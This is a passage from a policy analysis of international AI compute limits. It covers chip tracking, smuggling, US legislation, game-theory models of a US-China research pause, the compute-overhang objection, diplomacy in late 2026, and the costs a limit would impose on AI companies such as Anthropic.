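| 100 million, projection for December 2027 | 1.5 million | 15 times | 8 days |

Tracking 98.5% of a stock of 42 million chips would therefore leave 630,000 untracked, enough to break the cap several times over if one owner held them all. To bring the untracked chips below the cap, governments would have to track about 99.8% of the stock. For the much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, 98.5% is far too low, since 630,000 H100s could pass it in under half an hour. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and this example supports them.

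The example assumes the worst about who holds the chips. A country that hid 1.5% of its own stock would need to own about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, or 16% of the projected total, before the hidden part reached the cap. It would also have to hide the buildings. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 100 megawatts, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. A government could split 100,000 chips among 100 sites of 1,000 and accept slower training, but it would then have to keep all 100 sites hidden.

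The AI Futures Project thinks that a country could hide some chips without gaining much. In one branch of its scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has around 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. Under Gan's formula with an exponent of one half, the secret project would move at about 7% of the pace of a single open project that had all of those research chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

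That reassurance depends on letting lawful compute keep growing. If a speed limit held every lawful project to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the secret project would have five times as many chips as any of them. A given number of hidden chips matters more under a tighter limit, so a government that wants a strict limit also needs a much better register than Plan A's.

Smugglers already move chips on this scale. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China secretly in three months. At $40,000 each, the price Astral Codex Ten gives for an H100, that would be 25,000 chips, and a year at the same pace would supply the whole 100,000. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company. They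 then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is supposed to catch the smugglers, has very limited resources. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would not depend on other governments' cooperation.

A company can also rent chips instead of smuggling them. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, they all pass a location check. Ordinary phones and computers are a more distant worry. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret.

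### Location checks in law

The United States is close to making location checks compulsory for chips that go abroad. The Trump administration's AI plan recommended exploring such checks in July 2025, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. It would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The department would have 180 days to do so, Legis1 reports. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

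The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill. By November the administration had given lawmakers technical advice on the package of chip measures but had not endorsed the package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last committee chairman whose agreement the Act needed agreed to it in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the president signs this one by the end of December, the 180 days will run out by about the end of June 2027.

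The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that without location checks the government must either block many legitimate exports or let large numbers of chips be diverted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that adding such features to chips could give hackers a way in. The Act doesn't specify a method, so the risk depends on what manufacturers choose. Timing a chip's reply, signed with a key the chip already has, should add much less risk than a new tracking device or a remote off-switch.

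Even if the Act passes, it won't limit how fast chips may run, and it won't apply to chips that stay in American data centres, where the leading companies do much of their training. It would help a future speed limit mainly by getting companies and officials used to checking chips.

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in any of about 20 other listed countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule limits computing speed, much like the proposed speed limits, but applies only to some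 customers. The report adds that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which an inspector would want to compare.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Whistleblowers could help catch cases that location checks miss, such as a shell company that switches off its chips and sells them.

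### Penalties, and who could impose them

A government can punish companies in its own country directly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company that expected a breach to give it a decisive lead might accept the fine. A fine also wouldn't undo the training run, and even if a regulator ordered the company to delete the model, somebody could keep a copy.

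Under ControlAI's plan, a regulator could impose a harsher penalty by withdrawing a data centre's compute licence, which would force it to close. But this would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and regulators might hesitate to do it to a company that hospitals and banks rely on.

People who smuggle chips can be sent to prison. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports.

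The strongest American penalty against foreign companies is probably cutting off their chip supply. Under the November rule, a data centre operator that already serves the listed companies has 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions. The Commerce Department could also put offenders on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them, and could limit imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A company that can't buy new chips would soon fall behind. If a rival starts with the same compute and increases it 2.2-fold a year, the company will have less than half as much as the rival after one year. The threat is weaker against China, which makes some AI chips of its own, and it doesn't stop an offender from using the chips it already has.

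Under Plan A, existing chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Each country might also build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new centres without attacking its home territory. A critical essay that is also called *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side shuts the chips down, and asks whether it means "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This seems a serious gap, because most alleged breaches would probably be ambiguous, such as a training run with slightly inconsistent records.

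Scher and colleagues include a dispute process. Countries would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt the offender's AI work by other means. Member countries would also refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives governments a reason to join. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles so that nobody could remove the chips.

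But the inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to decide whether a refusal was proof enough to justify sanctions.

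## Can rival countries keep a joint limit?

Inspections and penalties matter only if governments sign a limit and still want to keep it some years later. The United States and China would both gain from a slower race, since each would have more time to make AI safe. But each would gain even more by secretly carrying on while the other slowed down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when two governments in this position would keep an agreement.

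### The race as a game

Li Gan models a pause as a game between two countries, a leader and a follower. Each government either pauses its capability research or advances. Gan gives every outcome a score that combines the country's chance of survival, its share of control over advanced AI and its development costs.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
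| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

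Gan chose the numbers behind these scores for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to a country and full control over AI is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one succeeds in a breakout, a secret or sudden breach that gives it a decisive lead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's score by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Two countries that pause therefore score 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each, and two that race score 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each.

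Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that when inspectors catch one country cheating, the other restarts its own research and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6. A cheating country then gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught, so it does no better than an honest country unless its chance of success is above 68%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of secret programmes, but they have to do it before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. Its length depends mostly on how far ahead the leader is and how fast the follower can catch up.

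### Who is ahead, and by how much

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the American share of AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, but gives no source. A critique of Plan A by the research organisation Forethought uses 80% for the United States and 8% for China. By the last two estimates, China would have between a tenth and a fifth of America's compute. Counts by location also miss American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

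The gap in chipmaking looks wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they are allowed to buy, while China tries to build up its own industry. Bessent has an interest in showing that American policy works, but the compute shares also suggest a wide gap.

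The gap between the two countries' best models is much shorter. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and Gan uses six. A country with so much less compute can stay this close because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Its developers can read published research, study the leader's models and hire people who have worked on them. Gan calls this diffusion, and writes the follower's speed as the sum of two parts:

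follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The follower's own research obeys the same law as any developer's, so it speeds up as the follower gains compute and its models improve. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 10.6%.

### How long the leader could pause alone

If the leader stops, diffusion is fast at first and then fades, because there is less and less left to copy. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to draw level is

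catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The AI Futures Project judged that a follower about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. For both figures to hold, u must be about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, where compute and research productivity also grow, the share is 81%. Nobody has measured it directly.

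In the model, the United States could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. It could slow down for longer and still stay ahead if it used at least 0.86% of its compute for capability research. If it used only 0.5% for capability research and a quarter for safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

Staying ahead doesn't make a one-sided limit safe, though. Gan simulated several of the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals while the trailing country kept racing. With both countries at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe was 80%. Minimum shares that left 5% of American compute for capability research and reserved 25% for safety cut it to 41%. A rule that companies must use older models for AI research raised it to 87%, and a cap on monthly risk raised it to 97%. These two rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI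 is most capable, so the trailing country can catch up and the world has two very dangerous projects at once. The percentages depend on an assumption that a full-speed American project alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the comparison is a good reason to test any domestic limit against a rival that ignores it.

A joint pause avoids the problem of a racing rival. In the same simulation, the chance of catastrophe was 27% when both countries paused for 12 months and continued safety research, and 7% when they did so for 24 months. Both figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance with a 24-month pause is 79%, because the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period of development.

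### Why the response window shrinks

Under Gan's joint pause, both countries stop capability research but keep buying chips. The follower stays six months behind, but a secret programme it launches late in the pause would have far more compute than one launched at the start. With compute doubling every six months, the programme would take 12 months to catch the leader if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.74 months if it began after two.

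A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter, so inspectors have to find breaches faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's model, the two conditions together set the shortest window at which an agreement can survive:

critical window = monitoring cost × ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / (2.5 − 1.0)

The monitoring cost is what each country pays for inspections that would find, on average, one breach a month. Gan sets it at 27, on the same scale as the scores, which makes the critical window 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window after 18.9 months, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for the inspections.

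If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last longer, holding through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before the pause ends. At double the cost, the countries would never sign. The agreement would last only 10.9 months if the leader needed two months to restart its research after an alarm. It would hold to month 25.5 if both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because cooperation would then be worth more.

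These dates depend on the inputs, and Gan says they aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that a breakout becomes decisive as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that didn't notice the breakout and restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, a breakout wouldn't be worth attempting.

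The governments' beliefs about danger matter even more. If both thought that racing carried no risk of catastrophe, the gain from cooperating would shrink to the 0.6 they saved on development, breaking out would be more tempting, and the critical window would rise to about 54 months, so no agreement could start. Believing that the risk is very high also makes an agreement harder to sustain. If governments believed the 80% risk in Gan's simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Six months of safety research would make the race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

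### What a cap on compute growth would change

Gan's proof that the window must eventually close assumes that compute keeps growing, which a cap on growth would prevent. If both countries paused research and stopped adding chips, a secret programme would have no more compute in the third year than on the first day, and the follower's catch-up time would stay the same.

The window would also be longer from the start, because the follower couldn't add chips while catching up. Setting growth to zero in Gan's equation, with everything else unchanged, gives a window of about 15.1 months. This stays above the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement would hold indefinitely. A looser cap has a smaller but still large effect. Given a long enough planned pause, the agreement would hold for about 42 months if compute doubled every year instead of every six months, and for about 88 months if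 it doubled every two years.

The freeze matters even more when the follower has a realistic amount of compute. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while China appears to have a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute. Gan also considers stronger followers that are still six months behind. The table converts their research speeds into compute, using Gan's assumption that speed grows with the square root of compute, and gives their catch-up times under a complete freeze.

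| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time, compute growing | Agreement holds until | Catch-up time, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (main case) | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 | 15.1 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 | 11.2 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 | 9.3 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | Never starts | 7.2 months |
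| 100% | None | 4.4 months | Never starts | 5.1 months |

In Gan's framework, a pause in research alone would hold for two and a half to eight months at China's estimated share of compute. If compute were frozen too, the pause would last indefinitely, even if the follower had half the leader's compute. This is probably the framework's best argument for limiting compute as well as research. Between countries with equal compute, however, a freeze would not be enough unless inspections also became cheaper.

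The calculation assumes that Chinese companies use the same fraction of their compute for research as American ones and get as much from each chip. It also keeps the leader's response window at 12 months, as Gan does, and leaves the payoffs unchanged, although a freeze would deprive both countries of new AI services. With a 12-month window, the gain from cooperating could fall by about 16% before the agreement failed.

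Under a growth cap without a research pause, both countries would keep improving their models, only more slowly. A country with five times as much compute as its rival would do its own research about 2.2 times as fast. Gan shows that a follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, so the leader would stay ahead. Cheating would also bring less benefit, since a country would need four times as many chips to double its pace. But capability would keep rising, and the time gained would eventually run out.

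It is harder to see why China would agree to freeze a ratio of five or ten to one to its disadvantage. A limit modelled on the SALT agreements might give both sides the same ceiling, which would let China catch up in compute and so shorten the response window. A freeze at present levels would preserve the window but leave China permanently weaker, and Gan finds that unequal stakes undermine an agreement. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in an open race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the research pause would last 2.9 months instead of 18.9. Negotiators would have to compensate China for the inequality, perhaps with access to models or a share of the profits.

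### The "dry tinder" objection

Compute that piles up unused under a limit, called a compute overhang, is dangerous because it would all become available at once if the limit failed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, in which the United States and China hold back algorithms while data centres keep growing. It compares the plan to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire.

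Forethought uses figures from the AI Futures Project's own supplements, in which total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5) as without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

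Those multiples imply a research exponent of about 0.7. With Gan's exponent of one half, the explosion would be ten times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040, so a year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubted even that, because some steps take time however many chips are available. A researcher who must wait a week for the result of one experiment before designing the next can't shorten the week by running more experiments at once. The objection is sound for work in the physical world and for long training runs. It weakens the figure of 600 more than the general point, since a collapse that took a couple of months instead of a year would still leave governments little time to react.

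Forethought thinks the pause becomes unstable, because a single project that cheated could have superintelligence within a week, and each government would be tempted to cheat first for fear that the other would. It also thinks that if the deal broke down, the race would be more dangerous than if nobody had signed it.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving an ordinary intelligence explosion, a faster one can't lower its odds by much. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could create the danger that the plan is meant to avert.

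### Why Plan A lets compute grow

The AI Futures Project accepts that the overhang in Plan A is a real drawback. It still prefers more compute to better algorithms, partly because a new algorithm can leak to a hidden project, while inspectors can count chips and guards can protect them. If models become more capable because lawful data centres have more chips, a hidden project without those chips doesn't benefit.

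Its other reason is that spare compute can be used to make AI safer. Developers can currently read much of a model's reasoning because the model writes its steps out in words. More efficient systems might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. If compute were plentiful, governments could ban these systems and make up the lost performance with extra chips. One Plan A author calls this a "safety tax", and argues that how much of it the world can bear matters more than how many years a slowdown lasts. The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements, but they show that even a supporter of Plan A would much prefer a crude compute cap to no slowdown.

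A colleague of the same author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. The author puts the risk from a hidden project that overtakes the deal, or threatens to, at around 20%. Plan A therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, a way to remove the extra chips if the deal collapses. The sites in Mongolia and Canada serve this purpose, since the rival could reach them and the owner couldn't defend them. An owner forced to retreat would wreck its own machines before leaving. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", stocks of chips set aside in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

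Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then an intelligence explosion could take only days too. The cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were bombed. It could also have disabled the off-switches in its chips and moved troops in to defend the sites. Forethought's main doubt is whether other countries would be willing to punish a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck back. Under Plan A, a country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheat.

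China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would hold about 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%, but only 8% of the compute in cold storage to America's 80%. Destroying everything else would cut China's compute from a little over half of America's to a tenth. The punishment would have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of both economies. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that undefended data centres might tempt a government to strike first, seize them, or destroy them on a false alarm. Data centres within easy reach of an enemy create the pressure to shoot quickly that submarines remove by being able to survive a first nuclear strike.

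Forethought proposes starting with the opposite of Plan A, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. It concedes that this gives up readable reasoning sooner and lets more progress leak to hidden projects. Its main argument is that a hardware freeze keeps more options open. Governments could later allow more building if they found that they could verify its use, whereas reversing a building boom would mean demolishing hugely valuable factories. Forethought is unsure which route is safer overall, but this difference seems a strong reason to begin with a hardware freeze.

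### Does a compute limit reduce the overhang?

Whether rival countries can keep a joint limit depends on whether it restricts the number of chips or only their use. A cap on training runs, a licence that slows chips down and a pause in research all leave owners free to buy more hardware. After a three-year research pause with compute doubling every six months, each country would have 64 times as many chips, and its research would restart eight times as fast at the same level of capability. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, each would have about 11 times as many chips and restart about 3.3 times as fast. A cap on the total computation used for each model has the same weakness. A company with a million H100s could reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days, and on the day the cap ended it could start a run ten times as large.

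A limit on the number of chips prevents most of this. If it collapsed, companies would first have to make the chips and build data centres to hold them, and Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to that process. Idle chip factories would shorten the delay but not remove it.

Such a limit pushes effort towards algorithms. If efficiency kept tripling each year, methods would be 27 times as efficient after three years of frozen compute, though a shortage of chips for experiments would probably make the true figure lower. Companies would use most of these gains as they found them, so most wouldn't be an overhang in the strict sense. Capability would rise publicly during the limit, and regulators could see this and tighten the rules. Methods would still accumulate unused if they helped only in training runs larger than the cap allows, or if a regulator had banned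 them.

Plan A creates an overhang in algorithms as well as in chips. Companies would publish dangerous algorithms that nobody could lawfully use, and a cheater could adopt all of them at once. A hardware freeze has a similar problem, because better algorithms make every hidden chip more useful. After a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, 100,000 hidden H100s could do the work that takes 2.7 million today.

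A limit on chips therefore reduces the total overhang and moves part of what remains into algorithms. The algorithmic part is smaller and arrives more gradually, but it spreads more easily and nobody can take it back. A limit only on use lets the overhang grow, so the longer the limit lasts, the worse its collapse would be.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risk, but neither has publicly proposed a joint limit on compute. The main precedent is their November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry.

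Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

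In November, Bessent said the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A hotline could help settle whether a suspicious event was a breach or an accident, which any treaty would need, but it would give neither country a way to check what the other reports.

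Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". The agreement conflicts with one idea for rescuing Plan A. Forethought suggests that governments might have to let AI systems bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval, because leaders might hesitate too long. By Bessent's account, the agreement rules out any major military operation without a person involved.

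Competition continues alongside these talks. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but China still promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the summit.

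In Gan's model, export controls give the United States some extra time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, for example by guarding algorithms better, lengthens it to 14.9. But export controls already limit one side's compute, and that side's government may see a joint limit as a way of making the restriction permanent. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, which would give Beijing something it wants but also let its compute grow.

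Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come shared testing of models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a broad slowdown or pause. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the news agency that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the necessary coordination was currently "highly unrealistic".

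By that ranking, the talks are close to the second step, since exchanging test methods is less than agreeing to use the same tests. Reactions to Plan A show how far away the later steps are. Among the ten most common objections that thezvi collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Each objection assumes either that the other country's government is the one that needs persuading or that neither government can be persuaded. Neither government has yet faced a concrete offer, so the evidence for both objections is weak.

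The United States and China have few chances to agree on a joint limit soon. Their leaders are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* think this has made him less able to deliver what he promises Xi. CNA also reports that Trump has suggested China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips within about three years, after newer chips have overtaken them. Such sales would speed up the growth in computing power that a joint limit would have to stop.

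## What would a limit cost AI companies and their customers?

Any national or international compute limit would affect companies that have already agreed to buy far more computing power than they use today. Anthropic is the easiest of them to study because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026.

### Chips that companies have already promised to buy

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The contracts run for many years, but about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).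 Anthropic has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay that $70 billion. To meet the later commitments, it needs sales to keep growing, which takes more chips.

Many customers pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, so a chip that answers their questions earns money directly. But of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, only $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

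A company under a limit would want to cancel contracts for chips it could no longer use, but mostly it couldn't. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion even if it doesn't use the chips. Its deal with SpaceX's AI unit, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is much easier to leave, because from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Three months of that rent nearly equals Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter, so Anthropic could absorb a large cut in its computing by cancelling the deal, though SpaceX would then need another tenant.

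It is unclear whether a new law would release companies from the other contracts. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle recently tried something similar. After New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for one of its projects, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause for events beyond a company's control.

The suppliers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have themselves committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.9 trillion is for purchases and $1.3 trillion for leases, some lasting 30 years, and the total includes some unrelated items, such as content licences. Morgan Stanley also arrived at roughly $3 trillion, but for a different group of seven companies and a different set of obligations, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).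 These totals can't be added together, or to Anthropic's commitments, because part of what Google and Amazon are buying is for Anthropic.

Much of the money ends up with Nvidia. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or 93% of the company's sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia has in turn promised $390 billion to its suppliers.

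### A 30% cut, worked through

A hypothetical company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, pays $10 billion for chips it can't give back and has $7.5 billion of other costs. It uses 30% of the chips for customers and 70% for research. These figures are close to Anthropic's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts its third-quarter compute and infrastructure expenses at $10 billion, and the 30/70 split roughly matches Anthropic's in the first half of the year.

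Now suppose a rate cap lets the company use only 70% of its chips. The table shows two ways of coping with the cap. For comparison, it also includes a ceiling on training and the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute (70% for customers, 25% for safety research).

| Case | Chips for customers | Chips for research | Idle chips | Quarterly revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
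| No limit | 30% | 70% | None | $17 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Rate cap, both uses cut equally | 21% | 49% | 30% | $11.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Rate cap, customers protected | 30% | 40% | 30% | $17 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Ceiling on training one model | 30% | 70% | None | $17 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Share floors, no new customers | 30% | 13% | 57% | $17 billion | $0.5 billion |

Cutting computation for customers and research equally would cause a very large loss, though slightly less than the table shows, because commissions to the cloud companies that resell Claude would fall with sales. A sensible company would keep serving its customers and take the whole cut out of research. Its revenue wouldn't change and, assuming Gan's exponent of one half, its research would continue at about 76% of its former pace, though it would still be paying $3 billion a quarter for idle chips.

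That looks manageable only if the company isn't growing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. If customers' use of chips grew that fast and efficiency stood still, they would need 44% of the original chips after one quarter and 65% after two, leaving 5% for research. The company would soon have to turn customers away or nearly stop its research. Better software would delay that choice. Serving 43% more customers with each chip would fully offset the cut. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, lowered customers' cost per task by about 40%, partly through efficiency and partly through a lower price.

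A ceiling on the compute used for one model leaves every chip free for other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the compute cost of training a frontier model at about $500 million, which is 5% of this company's quarterly bill. If the ceiling cut the run by 30%, the company would have $150 million worth of chip time to use for customers or experiments. It would lose whatever advantage the bigger model would have brought. The effect would be larger for the next generation of models, which are expected to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion per run, according to the same report.

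The share floors protect sales and restrict research most. If the company found no new customers, it could keep only 43% of its chips busy, because more than two chips would have to serve customers for each one doing research. Only about 2% of all its chips would be working on capability. If enough customers wanted the remaining capacity, the company could sell more than twice as much as before, which would be very good for its revenue. Anthropic might find many of those customers, since it told investors that demand had consistently exceeded the compute available.

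### Who loses and who might gain

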